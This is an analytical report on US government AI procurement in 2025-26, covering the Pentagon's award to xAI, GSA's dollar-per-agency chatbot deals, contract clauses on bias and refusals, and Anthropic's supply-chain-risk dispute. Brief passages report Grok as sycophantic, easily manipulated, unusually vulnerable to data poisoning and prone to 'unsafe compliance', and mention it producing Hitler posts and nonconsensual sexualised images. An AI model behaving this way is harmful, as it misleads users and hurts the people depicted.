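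The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) suggests why CDAO had left xAI out. Unnamed sources said that under Biden the office had declined to pursue any use of Grok because its guardrails were weak, its training data was hard to trace, and xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own model to find weaknesses). The National Security Agency also reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude.

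These sources were anonymous and spoke more than a year later, but their account is specific and fits Parham's. If it is right, CDAO had treated poor safety practice as a reason to avoid a developer, and stopped doing so between March and July 2025. The office did not answer NBC's written questions about why it chose xAI. HigherGov's record of what appears to be the xAI award doesn't give the selection criteria.

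The change could have an innocent explanation. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told NBC that the department benefits from working with as many organisations as possible. The department committed about $2 million at signing, so a prototype was a cheap way to test a fourth supplier.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, suspected favouritism. In the early months of 2025, Musk had led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal contracts and staff. In a letter to Hegseth on 10 September, Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk during that time and whether it had gone through a "DOGE review". She also asked about xAI's scope of work, how the Defense Department would use Grok and who would answer for any failures, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million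 Contract* (2025). An extract on her website, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), adds that she asked how xAI's contract differed from the other three.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon added xAI only under Trump | Parham's account, and the Journal's sources on CDAO's earlier refusal | Parham left four months before the award and does not know who added xAI or why |
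| Musk's government role helped xAI win | He was a White House adviser during part of the planning, with access to sensitive contracting data, according to Warren | Warren asked whether he had discussed the award, but her office's summary gives no evidence that he had |
| xAI had allies in the administration | Katie Miller, the wife of a senior Trump aide, went to work for xAI and promoted its government launch | Her promotion of the launch does not show that she influenced the selection |

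The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. The evidence for the other two shows that Musk and his allies had opportunities to influence the award, but not that they used them. By June Musk and Trump were feuding in public, and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. That makes a personal favour from the president less likely in July, though the Pentagon may have picked xAI before the feud began.

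Warren asked for answers by 24 September 2025, but no reply appears to be public. The agreements the government later released partly answer her question about how they differ, since xAI's has the same main provisions as the other three. In July 2026, she was still complaining of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers" about its AI contracts (Warren 2026).

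### What CDAO said about testing

In its announcement, CDAO credited frontier companies with pioneering work on the risks of AI but did not mention any testing of their models. DefenseScoop asked what the office had done before the awards to show that the models could be trusted for military work. A defense official replied by email that the department "will assess" opportunities and risks as part of prototyping and was using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to elaborate.

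The wording suggests that most of the assessment would come after the award, though it doesn't rule out earlier checks.

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called this a missed opportunity. He was "all for" experimenting with the models, but thought CDAO should have said it was working with each company to understand how the company tested and red-teamed its model. At the centre he had talked about testing while keeping sensitive details private, because he felt he owed the public that much. He pointed out that officers might use these models for intelligence analysis and operational plans, where invented answers could have serious consequences. Before anyone used them that way, he wanted to see the companies' own test results and independent government tests.

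Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. With the weights, government testers can do much more than prompt the model and read its answers. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not respond.

Khlaaf argued that proper testing usually takes much longer than these awards allowed. She also thought that experiments without such testing could do damage. If a developer trains a model on military data, for example, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers.

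Her point about time applies especially to xAI. CDAO had been planning for about five months when Parham left, but it could have considered xAI for at most about four months before the award. Still, testing a prototype after the award is defensible if it happens before anyone relies on the answers. Shanahan's complaint is harder to dismiss, because CDAO could have outlined its testing without revealing secrets.

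### What the agreements require

The contract text that The Intercept quotes includes the risk-forecasting exercises but does not require testing a model before the award. The one quoted task headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" comes from The Intercept's disputed OpenAI document and covers only OpenAI's models. The redacted pages may contain more.

The department told NBC News of one condition, that each company must get its models authorised for the government networks they will run on. This requirement applies after the award and differs from testing the quality of the models' answers, since a chatbot on a secure network could still invent an intelligence report.

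Authorisation can still delay a developer considerably. Parham said authorisation had taken OpenAI and Anthropic more than a year, and that xAI was "far, far, far, far behind". In December 2025 the War Department announced an agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil, planned for early 2026, but Grok was not added until the end of August.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, tested Grok before signing a deal. Its AI safety team tried to reproduce the July failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4, checked for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports, citing an official, that the team then decided Grok 4 could be used within its guidelines. FedScoop also reported that the agency's methods covered resistance to attack and the capacity to spread hate speech. GSA signed the deal in September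 2025, at 42 cents per agency. CDAO could have run similar checks before signing, or asked GSA to help.

The Journal reported in February 2026 that, after Grok passed those tests, a GSA team found it had a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", apparently meaning that without extra filters it was too willing to do what users asked. GSA officials also considered it too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and the concerns reached the agency's head, Ed Forst, according to Futurism. GSA's Josh Gruenbaum defended its review as rigorous. GSA was not testing Grok for military work, so neither his defence nor the earlier approval shows how it would perform there.

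### Safety documents at the time of the award

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told NBC News in July 2025 that Grok was "probably the least safe" of the four companies' systems. He noted that xAI had chosen not to release the safety reports that had become standard for leading models. Such reports usually describe what a developer tested before release and what went wrong.

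Anthropic gave DefenseScoop the most evidence of its safety work. It cited "rigorous safety testing", certification under an international standard for managing AI, and rankings that placed Claude among the models that are hardest to trick and least likely to invent answers. Anthropic had also published its AI Safety Level scheme, which it had applied to government customers in 2024. None of this was a test for the Pentagon's purposes, and Anthropic gave no details of any testing with or for the department.

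A safety report from xAI might not have predicted the Hitler posts, because they followed a change to the prompt. But it would have given CDAO something to check, and xAI's failure to publish one was public knowledge before the award.

### Grok on classified networks

On 12 January 2026 Hegseth announced at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that Grok would run alongside Gemini inside the Pentagon's network. He promised that leading models would be on every unclassified and classified network "very soon". Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reported that Grok had caused a worldwide outcry days earlier by generating sexualised images of people without their consent.

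Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) cites a source who said that in February xAI accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. A defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement allowing Grok to be used in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), published the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum. The Pentagon needed a possible replacement for Claude, and xAI was the first of Anthropic's three competitors to agree.

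A team under Matthew Johnson, the Defense Department's chief of responsible AI, had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and questioned whether the chatbot met government ethics standards. Johnson resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources, though he did not confirm this. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. Gregory Allen, who had worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, did not think Grok matched Claude across the abilities the department cared about.

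Officials found Grok good at playing an enemy in war games. An overly compliant model may suit that role because a cautious one could refuse to propose an attack.

In March, Warren (2026) asked for the classified agreement and for details of any testing and evaluation of Grok. She also asked how the department would stop Grok from leaking secrets, noting that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google searches the year before. The agreement is still secret, and "all lawful use" is its only publicly known term. The OpenAI and Google agreements reportedly include wording that at least discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. No such wording has been reported in xAI's agreement, although the unreleased text may contain some.

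By 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, xAI had become part of SpaceX. Fortune now calls Grok's operator SpaceXAI. The merger joined a newcomer to military AI with an established defense supplier. According to Mathews, Musk's companies had already won more than $38 billion in government contracts. A dispute over Grok could now put the Pentagon at odds with a company it also needs for space launches, which would make Grok harder to drop. SpaceX also has much more to lose from such a dispute than xAI did alone.

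During his feud with Trump in June 2025, Musk had threatened to decommission the Dragon capsule, NASA's main way of getting astronauts to the International Space Station. This showed how a political quarrel might affect supply. The threat concerned a civilian programme, but it was more explicit than any threat to withhold a product that Anthropic is known to have made before its designation.

### Whether safety practice counted

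No public document makes a good safety record a condition of the 2025 awards. After the award, the department said that Grok's risks did not justify excluding it, which suggests that officials considered its safety record at some point, perhaps only after the decision. Safety may therefore have been a factor, but not one strong enough to delay xAI's agreement by even a few weeks. The selection criteria and the officials' assessment of xAI, which would show how much safety counted, are not public.

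The case for testing after award is much weaker for the 2026 classified agreement, which followed warnings from several agencies and the Pentagon's own responsible-AI staff. By then the department was openly enforcing a different condition, that companies accept any lawful use of their models. xAI accepted it and gained classified access in the same week that Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic.

The government could make testing a condition of future awards. NIST, the federal standards agency, says its AI centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that developers had not yet released.

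## Government-wide deals for a dollar or less

While the Pentagon's prototype agreements were getting under way, the same four companies offered their models to the rest of the federal government. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced prices of $1 per agency for ChatGPT and Claude, 47 cents for Gemini and 42 cents for Grok. Each offer had an end date, and by late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had switched to charging agencies by usage. GSA had also written rules by then for what a model sold to the government must do.

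### The four offers

OneGov is GSA's programme for negotiating software prices once for the whole government, directly with software makers. According to GSA (2025), it supports a March 2025 executive order on consolidating federal purchases. Agencies then order through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the catalogue on 5 August 2025 and announced the first dollar deal, with OpenAI, the next day.

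| Product | Price per agency | Term | Who could buy it | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year | Executive branch | 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, training, a user community |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | Up to one year | All three branches | New models as Anthropic released them, technical support |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 | "Through 2026" | Federal agencies | Search, image and video tools, ready-made agents and a way to build more |
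| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies | xAI engineers, training, an upgrade path to other subscriptions |

OpenAI's offer covered the executive branch workforce (*Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce*, 2025). Anthropic's also included Congress and the courts, although they would have to approve the deal and order through their own contracts (GSA, 2025). The OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini offers were all due to expire on 30 September 2026, so "through 2026" in the Gemini announcement probably meant the government's fiscal year.

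The products also differed in security. Claude for Government and Google's cloud products met FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's shared security approval for cloud services handling unclassified data. GSA said the 42-cent version of Grok came with an upgrade path to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's impact levels, with more features and higher usage limits. An agency would probably have needed the upgrade to use Grok for sensitive work.

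### What the discount was worth

Before the OneGov deal, agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise from GSA's catalogue for $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 10,000 staff would have paid $1.91 million a year to cover everybody. Under the deal it would pay $1, a nominal discount of $1,909,999.

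The agency probably wouldn't have bought 10,000 subscriptions, though. If it would have bought 2,000, OpenAI gave up $382,000 in sales and gave another 8,000 people access to ChatGPT. If the old price came back, the agency would pay between $382,000 and $1.91 million, depending on how many of its staff had come to rely on ChatGPT.

OpenAI's costs may have been far lower. As of early 2025, its government users had averaged about 200 messages each over 13 months. At that rate, 10,000 staff would send 2 million messages over the same period. Assuming, hypothetically, that each answer cost one cent, the computing would cost $20,000, with training and support extra. The one-dollar fee wouldn't cover that, but $20,000 would be a modest marketing budget for reaching a whole agency.

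In September 2026, GSA said its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That comes to about $400 per employee, or roughly two full-price ChatGPT subscriptions each. Agencies are very unlikely to have bought that much, so most of the $1.4 billion is probably money they would never have spent.

### Why companies sold at a loss

At a price of a dollar, budget is no longer an obstacle, and the agency's own security review becomes the main one. Sources told FedScoop in August 2025 that the prices seemed meant to speed up adoption and push officials to approve the tools faster. A developer that passes an agency's review during a cheap trial year doesn't have to wait for it later, when the agency has substantial money to spend.

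OpenAI's offer also included courses, and xAI's and Anthropic's included help from technical staff. Employees who learn on one chatbot can switch to another fairly easily because the products are so alike, but the work an office has built around a model is harder to move. Google's offer let federal workers create AI agents and included NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents the user supplies. A permits office that had built 50 agents to sort applications would have to rebuild and test all of them before leaving Google.

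The companies may also have wanted goodwill. PYMNTS suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could gain practical feedback and political favour while Washington was still debating how to regulate AI. A desire for goodwill seems most plausible for xAI, after Musk's feud with Trump in June 2025. In GSA's September announcement, Musk thanked "President Trump and his administration" and said he looked forward to working with them.

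Once OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for a dollar, its competitors also had a defensive reason to cut their prices. If a company had kept charging normal prices, it might have found a year later that agencies had settled on a competitor's product. The small differences in price were for show, since no agency would choose Grok over Claude to save 58 cents. The four companies therefore had to compete on quality, security and support.

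### What the buying-in rule covers

The Federal Acquisition Regulation has long defined a related practice, "buying-in," as submitting an offer below expected costs in the hope of recovering the loss later from the same customer. A company might recover the loss by raising the contract amount after the award, for example through overpriced changes, or by winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices.

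The rule doesn't ban low offers, but it warns that buying-in can reduce competition or lead to poor work. It tells contracting officers to stop the company from recovering its losses by charging more for contract changes, or for follow-on contracts where the government analyses the company's costs. It also advises them to get a price commitment for as much of the programme as practical, for instance with a multiyear contract or priced options.

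The OneGov offers clearly meet the first part of the definition. Whether they meet the rest depends on what the companies expected to charge afterwards. A developer that loses money for a year and then charges agencies its ordinary commercial price recovers the loss without charging an artificially high price. The instruction on follow-on contracts would also have little effect, because the government normally judges commercial software by its market price and doesn't examine what it costs to produce.

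The advice about price commitments is more relevant. GSA could have required each company joining OneGov in 2025 to state its price for the second and third years. None of GSA's four announcements mentions such a price, so an agency deciding in autumn 2025 whether to build its work around a model had no public figure for the model's price from October 2026.

### Lock-in and competition

GSA mainly defends the deals as a way for agencies to experiment. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". This is a good reason for a trial, because an agency can't easily tell from a sales presentation whether a chatbot will help its claims staff. Participation was optional, and an agency could try all four products for $2.89. When it announced the Gemini deal, GSA also argued that several options would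 keep the government's suppliers competing.

The objection is that a trial covering a whole agency for a year can become hard to end. By October 2026 agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing", according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). An agency can protect itself by running two models side by side and keeping its documents and instructions in formats that both can use. But that takes staff time, which an office paying a dollar for software has little immediate reason to spend.

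More than 230 companies signed a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that such models help users avoid lock-in to one provider, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Many signatories had their own interest in this. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both were selling closed models through OneGov at the time.

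The deals are probably hardest on smaller companies. A start-up that sells a document-summarising tool for $50 per user can't match a price of a dollar for a whole agency, and it doesn't have investors willing to cover the difference across the federal government. It could still compete on specialised work, or build its product on one of the four models. GSA said it would welcome offers from other AI companies, but this mostly helps companies that can afford to sell at a loss.

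### From a dollar to paying by the token

OpenAI was the first to replace its offer. Its new agreement, announced on 10 September 2026, runs for 27 months from 1 October and gives agencies 50 percent off the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agencies pay no access fee and have no minimum spend. State, local and tribal governments can use it too.

OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, as Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. For the agency with 10,000 staff, that fee would have been $1.8 million a year, close to the old subscription price. OpenAI said more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT and that the new deal would extend access to about 23 million people.

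Anthropic extended its first offer by a month, to 31 October (Will, 2026). FedScoop reported the price as $1 per user, but GSA's 2025 announcement gave it as $1 per agency. An agency with 10,000 users would pay $10,000 at the first price and $1 at the second. On 27 October, GSA announced a new agreement with 40 percent off Claude tokens and no minimum purchase.

Google has kept its low price for longer, extending the 47-cent offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The Gemini deal also gives agencies 20 percent off Google's cloud services, so Google can earn something from an agency that pays almost nothing for the model. xAI's offer runs until March 2027.

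Paying by the token is fairer to an agency whose staff rarely use the tool, but makes the bill harder to predict. Suppose 9,500 of the agency's 10,000 staff each use $10 worth of tokens a month at list price, and 500 programmers and analysts run agents that use $400 worth each. With OpenAI's 50 percent discount, the first group would cost $570,000 a year and the second $1.2 million. The total of $1.77 million is nearly what subscriptions for everybody used to cost, and 5 percent of the staff would account for about two-thirds of it.

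Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, has described the same problem in the private sector, where a few heavy users can turn successful adoption into "a budgeting challenge". Gartner, another research firm, said vendors weren't open enough about how they count and bill tokens. A percentage discount also leaves the agency with some of the risk of price increases. If OpenAI doubled its list price, an agency with a 50 percent discount would pay the old list price. GSA called the new pricing "stable", but in its announcement it promised a stable discount and didn't mention a cap on the list price.

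Even so, the renewal prices don't look like the artificially high prices in the buying-in rule. Both companies are charging agencies well below their commercial rates, probably because agencies can still switch to a competitor. A better test will come when the new discounts end (for OpenAI, at the end of 2028), after agencies have had three years to build their work around these products.

At about the same time, GSA also ended free access to USAi, its own AI platform for agencies (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

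### Rules on bias and refusals

Buying through GSA also brings conditions on how a model behaves. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to stop the government buying AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". The White House budget office followed in December with guidance that required AI contractors to document and disclose more about their models and agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

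GSA turned this into a draft contract clause in March 2026, the same month Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required models to be truthful and neutral and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A contractor that lost its contract for violating these principles would have to pay the agency's reasonable costs of removing the system.

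The same draft also covered refusals, which have little to do with political bias. It gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the developer's "discretionary policies". If a benefits agency wanted to use a model for a lawful search of claimants' social media posts for signs of fraud, the developer could not have used a filter to block it, even if its usage policy prohibited that kind of monitoring.

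The draft added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, so refusals learned in training could apparently have stayed. Hegseth's January memorandum contains no such exception. The draft also let an agency and a contractor negotiate different licence terms for a particular order, except on bias. A developer in Anthropic's position could therefore have asked a civilian agency for an exception without asking GSA to change its rules.

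Some terms in the draft would have reduced vendor lock-in. Contractors would have had to let agencies export their documents, conversation histories and knowledge bases in open formats, and could not have trained models on government data. The draft also required contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new model before withdrawing the old one. An agency that switched vendors could have taken its files with it, but would still have had to rebuild and test any AI agents it had made.

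After industry objected, GSA published a second draft in June. Crowell & Moring found that this draft limited the government's licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. Under that wording, an agency that had bought a model to answer letters from the public could not automatically use it to investigate members of the public. The draft dropped the reference to diversity but kept the "unbiased AI principles". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, partly because it would make platform companies responsible for models they didn't control.

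The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before completing a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively and admit uncertainty. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers more biased or less truthful.

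The wording is milder, but the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the earlier drafts allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. When an agency paid a dollar a year, a suspension cost the developer almost no revenue, but under token pricing it immediately stops the developer's income from that agency.

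The clause also overrides a contractor's own policies and terms of service where they conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer therefore can't rely on its published usage policy alone to keep a limit that the clause contradicts.

### Anthropic's removal and return

In February 2026, about six months after Anthropic made its dollar offer, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA responded by removing the company from its purchasing lists, which closed the main route by which civilian agencies bought Claude. The dispute was over military use, and neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned civilian tasks such as summarising regulations or answering the public's letters. Even so, any agency that had spent the autumn building tools on Claude had to plan to replace them.

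Anthropic's offer was back on GSA's website by mid-September, after Judge Lin ruled against the president's order, with its new October end date. The agreement that followed, a month after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, offered civilian agencies 40 percent off. At the time, the government was removing Claude from military systems as a security risk.

Wilkinson said Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid. By then the Department of Health and Human Services had given the company a contract without competition, and FedScoop was reporting that it still raised questions.

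## Money and dependence on both sides

The dollar deals gave the developers a way into civilian agencies but almost no income, and the Pentagon's agreements brought in little more. Anthropic told prospective investors that government contracts account for less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The government could still seriously harm Anthropic, mainly through its suppliers and business customers. The Pentagon relied on Anthropic too, and took about seven months to replace Claude on its classified systems.

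### What the Pentagon paid, as a share of revenue

When OpenAI signed with CDAO in June 2025, it reported annualised revenue of $10 billion. CDAO obligated about $2 million, and the agreement now runs for two years, so that is about $1 million a year, or 0.01 percent of that revenue. If CDAO spent the full $200 million, OpenAI would get $100 million a year, or 1 percent.

AI companies' sales have since grown so much that even the $200 million ceiling looks small. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that pace, Anthropic would take in $67.2 billion a year, or $200 million about every 26 hours.

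The table compares these payments with the $903 million that Palantir earned from defense contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub. That figure shows roughly how much a very successful AI supplier can earn from the Pentagon.

| Yearly income from the Pentagon | Share of OpenAI's revenue in June 2025 | Share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (the obligation over two years) | 0.01% | 0.0015% |
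| $100 million (the ceiling over two years) | 1% | 0.15% |
| $903 million (as much as Palantir) | 9% | 1.3% |

Anthropic's figure of less than 1 percent covers all government agencies. At the third quarter's pace, that would be less than $672 million a year, and probably much less if the figure covers an earlier period. The figure may leave out some military use, because Palantir and Amazon supplied Claude to the Pentagon under their own contracts, and Anthropic may count their payments as commercial revenue.

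### When a customer has power over a supplier

A customer can account for a small share of a company's sales and still have power over it. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding work of resource dependence theory, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that outsiders gain influence over an organisation by controlling something it needs. The amount of influence depends on how important that resource is, how much say the outsider has over who gets it, and whether the organisation could get it elsewhere.

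Pfeffer and Salancik judge a resource's importance by its share of everything the organisation buys or sells, and by whether the organisation could keep going without it. Electricity may be a small part of a hospital's budget, for example, but the hospital would have to close if it lost power. They also consider how much each side depends on the other, since a customer can't easily threaten a supplier it badly needs.

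By this test, none of the four prototype agreements made its developer dependent on the Pentagon. Anthropic could lose every government contract and keep more than 99 percent of its revenue. But the government also controls or influences other things a developer needs, and developers are more likely to depend on it for those.

### Larger contracts later

The hope of larger contracts was a stronger reason to sign in 2025 than it is now. Military business on Palantir's scale would have added 9 percent to OpenAI's revenue when it signed, but only 1.3 percent to Anthropic's in late 2026. The Pentagon has also been slow to follow the prototypes with large awards. It extended OpenAI's work to classified networks by amending the original agreement, and a month later the recorded obligation had risen by one dollar.

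Developers can also earn money from military work through other contractors. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched the $100 million drone-swarm contest from which Google later withdrew. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, planned to use OpenAI's model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for the drones. If Applied Intuition pays OpenAI from its Pentagon funding, OpenAI earns money from the project without being a Pentagon contractor on it. Such indirect income could exceed what the developers earn directly from the Pentagon, but public contracting data would not show it.

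### Reputation with other buyers

A Pentagon award might persuade a bank or hospital that a model is secure enough to buy. All four developers publicised their awards, so they evidently saw some marketing value in them. But none of the four cases includes a customer who bought a model because the military had.

There is more evidence about the opposite effect, that a dispute with the government puts buyers off. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, that its dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). The company also said it "may experience material revenue losses", according to *Anthropic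 warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026).

Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about almost anything that could go wrong, and Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 pages, so its sales are better evidence. Revenue rose 45 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. The increase was about $5.2 billion, or 26 times the ceiling on its Pentagon contract. Mowshowitz considered this growth slow for Anthropic, and most of his explanations concerned its products, such as disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

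Anthropic may still have lost some sales because of the dispute, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. Lin's injunction was also in force for the whole quarter, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling came only five days before the quarter ended. Any loss of customers because of that ruling would show up in later results.

### Contractors who have to follow the Pentagon's rules

The Pentagon can also affect a developer's sales to companies that do government work. In March, Mayer Brown (2026) warned defense contractors that their military customers, or the larger contractors above them, might tell them not to use Anthropic's products on certain contracts.

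Companies outside the arms industry were worried too. Figma, which makes design software, had used Claude to build AI features into products it sells to federal agencies. It told investors in May that it might struggle to sell to the government if Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). That gives companies in Figma's position a reason to choose a different model for their next product, even if they have no complaint about Claude.

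Anthropic told its customers in March that the designation applied only to the use of Claude "as a direct part of" contracts with the department. That was a fair account of the law, but a cautious contractor might go further than the law requires. Suppose a company pays a hypothetical $1,000 a year for each of 1,000 employees to use Claude, and 50 of them work on Pentagon contracts. The law requires the company to move only those 50, which would cost Anthropic $50,000 a year. But the company would then have to run two AI systems and be able to prove that nobody had used Claude on Pentagon work. If it moved everybody to avoid that trouble, Anthropic would lose $1 million a year.

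This gives developers a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon than the Pentagon's own spending does. That reason grows with a developer's commercial success, because more of its customers will have government contracts.

### Chips, energy and regulation

Government rules can also stop a developer from selling a model at all. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer to ensure compliance, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) treated this as a political risk for anyone buying Anthropic's shares. The Commerce Department was hardly a customer, but its decision cut off far more business than the Pentagon could by cancelling a $200 million agreement.

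Anthropic listed the restrictions alongside the Pentagon dispute as examples of government action that could hurt it. That doesn't show the two are connected, and Commerce may have been worried only about what the models could do. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A company with that worry could see military work as a way to gain political support.

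Cases where military work earned a developer better treatment are hard to find. Toh and Ayoub note that Trump repealed a requirement for AI companies to disclose safety test results, tried to stop states from regulating AI, and relaxed export controls on advanced chips. But those policies helped much of the industry, including companies without Pentagon agreements. The four cases also show no connection between an agreement and a developer's supply of chips or electricity.

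The evidence for closer personal ties is better. In 2025 the Army made an OpenAI executive a lieutenant colonel in its reserve, along with executives from Palantir, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, to advise on its use of AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with industry. Pfeffer and Salancik described organisations bringing in outsiders whose support they need. Both sides did this here, since OpenAI had already put a former head of the National Security Agency on its board. Such ties can help a company get heard when officials make decisions, but they don't guarantee that the decisions will favour it.

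### The threat of exclusion

The most dangerous threat to Anthropic was Hegseth's post saying that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported. Amazon hosts Claude and also sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, so the post, read literally, would have made Amazon choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

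Anthropic can do without government sales, but not without the data centres that run Claude. According to Mowshowitz, it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and will need more. If its main suppliers had obeyed Hegseth, the company might not have survived, even though the government bought little from it. Judge Lin later struck down the ban, but competitors deciding whether to sign in the spring of 2026 could not be sure how the courts would rule.

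The timing of the companies' agreements suggests that fear mattered more to some than to others. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, so the ultimatum can't explain its decision. OpenAI began negotiating the day after the ultimatum and signed within hours of the announcement that Anthropic would be designated. It said it was trying to calm the dispute, but it may also have worried about being next. Google signed two months later, after it had seen the consequences, and it had a large cloud business to protect.

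A dispute would put more than xAI's AI contracts at risk, because SpaceX owns xAI. Deccan Chronicle reported that SpaceX, in a filing for a share sale, called strong relationships with US agencies critical to its business and said losing them could materially harm it. Toh and Ayoub describe SpaceX as the youngest of the 40 largest defense contractors.

Anthropic was unusually well placed to resist the threat. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, enough to absorb a long dispute. Unhappy investors will also find it hard to overrule the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic will generally choose most of the board. A company with less cash and ordinary shareholders might have given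 in.

### Companies built on defense work

Palantir and Anduril depend more heavily on the Pentagon than the four frontier developers do. Palantir's $903 million in defense revenue in 2025 was more than 100 times what CDAO obligated to all four at signing. Anduril earned $912 million. Both were much smaller than Lockheed Martin, the largest defense contractor, which Toh and Ayoub put at $76 billion.

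Palantir and Anduril both grew through defense contracts. Palantir's defense revenue was $15 million in 2011, and Anduril's was $27 million in 2019. Between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's typical growth was 143 percent a year, the fastest among the 100 largest defense contractors, and Palantir's was 54 percent. In 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Like CDAO's figures, this is a ceiling, but Palantir has a long record of turning such agreements into sales.

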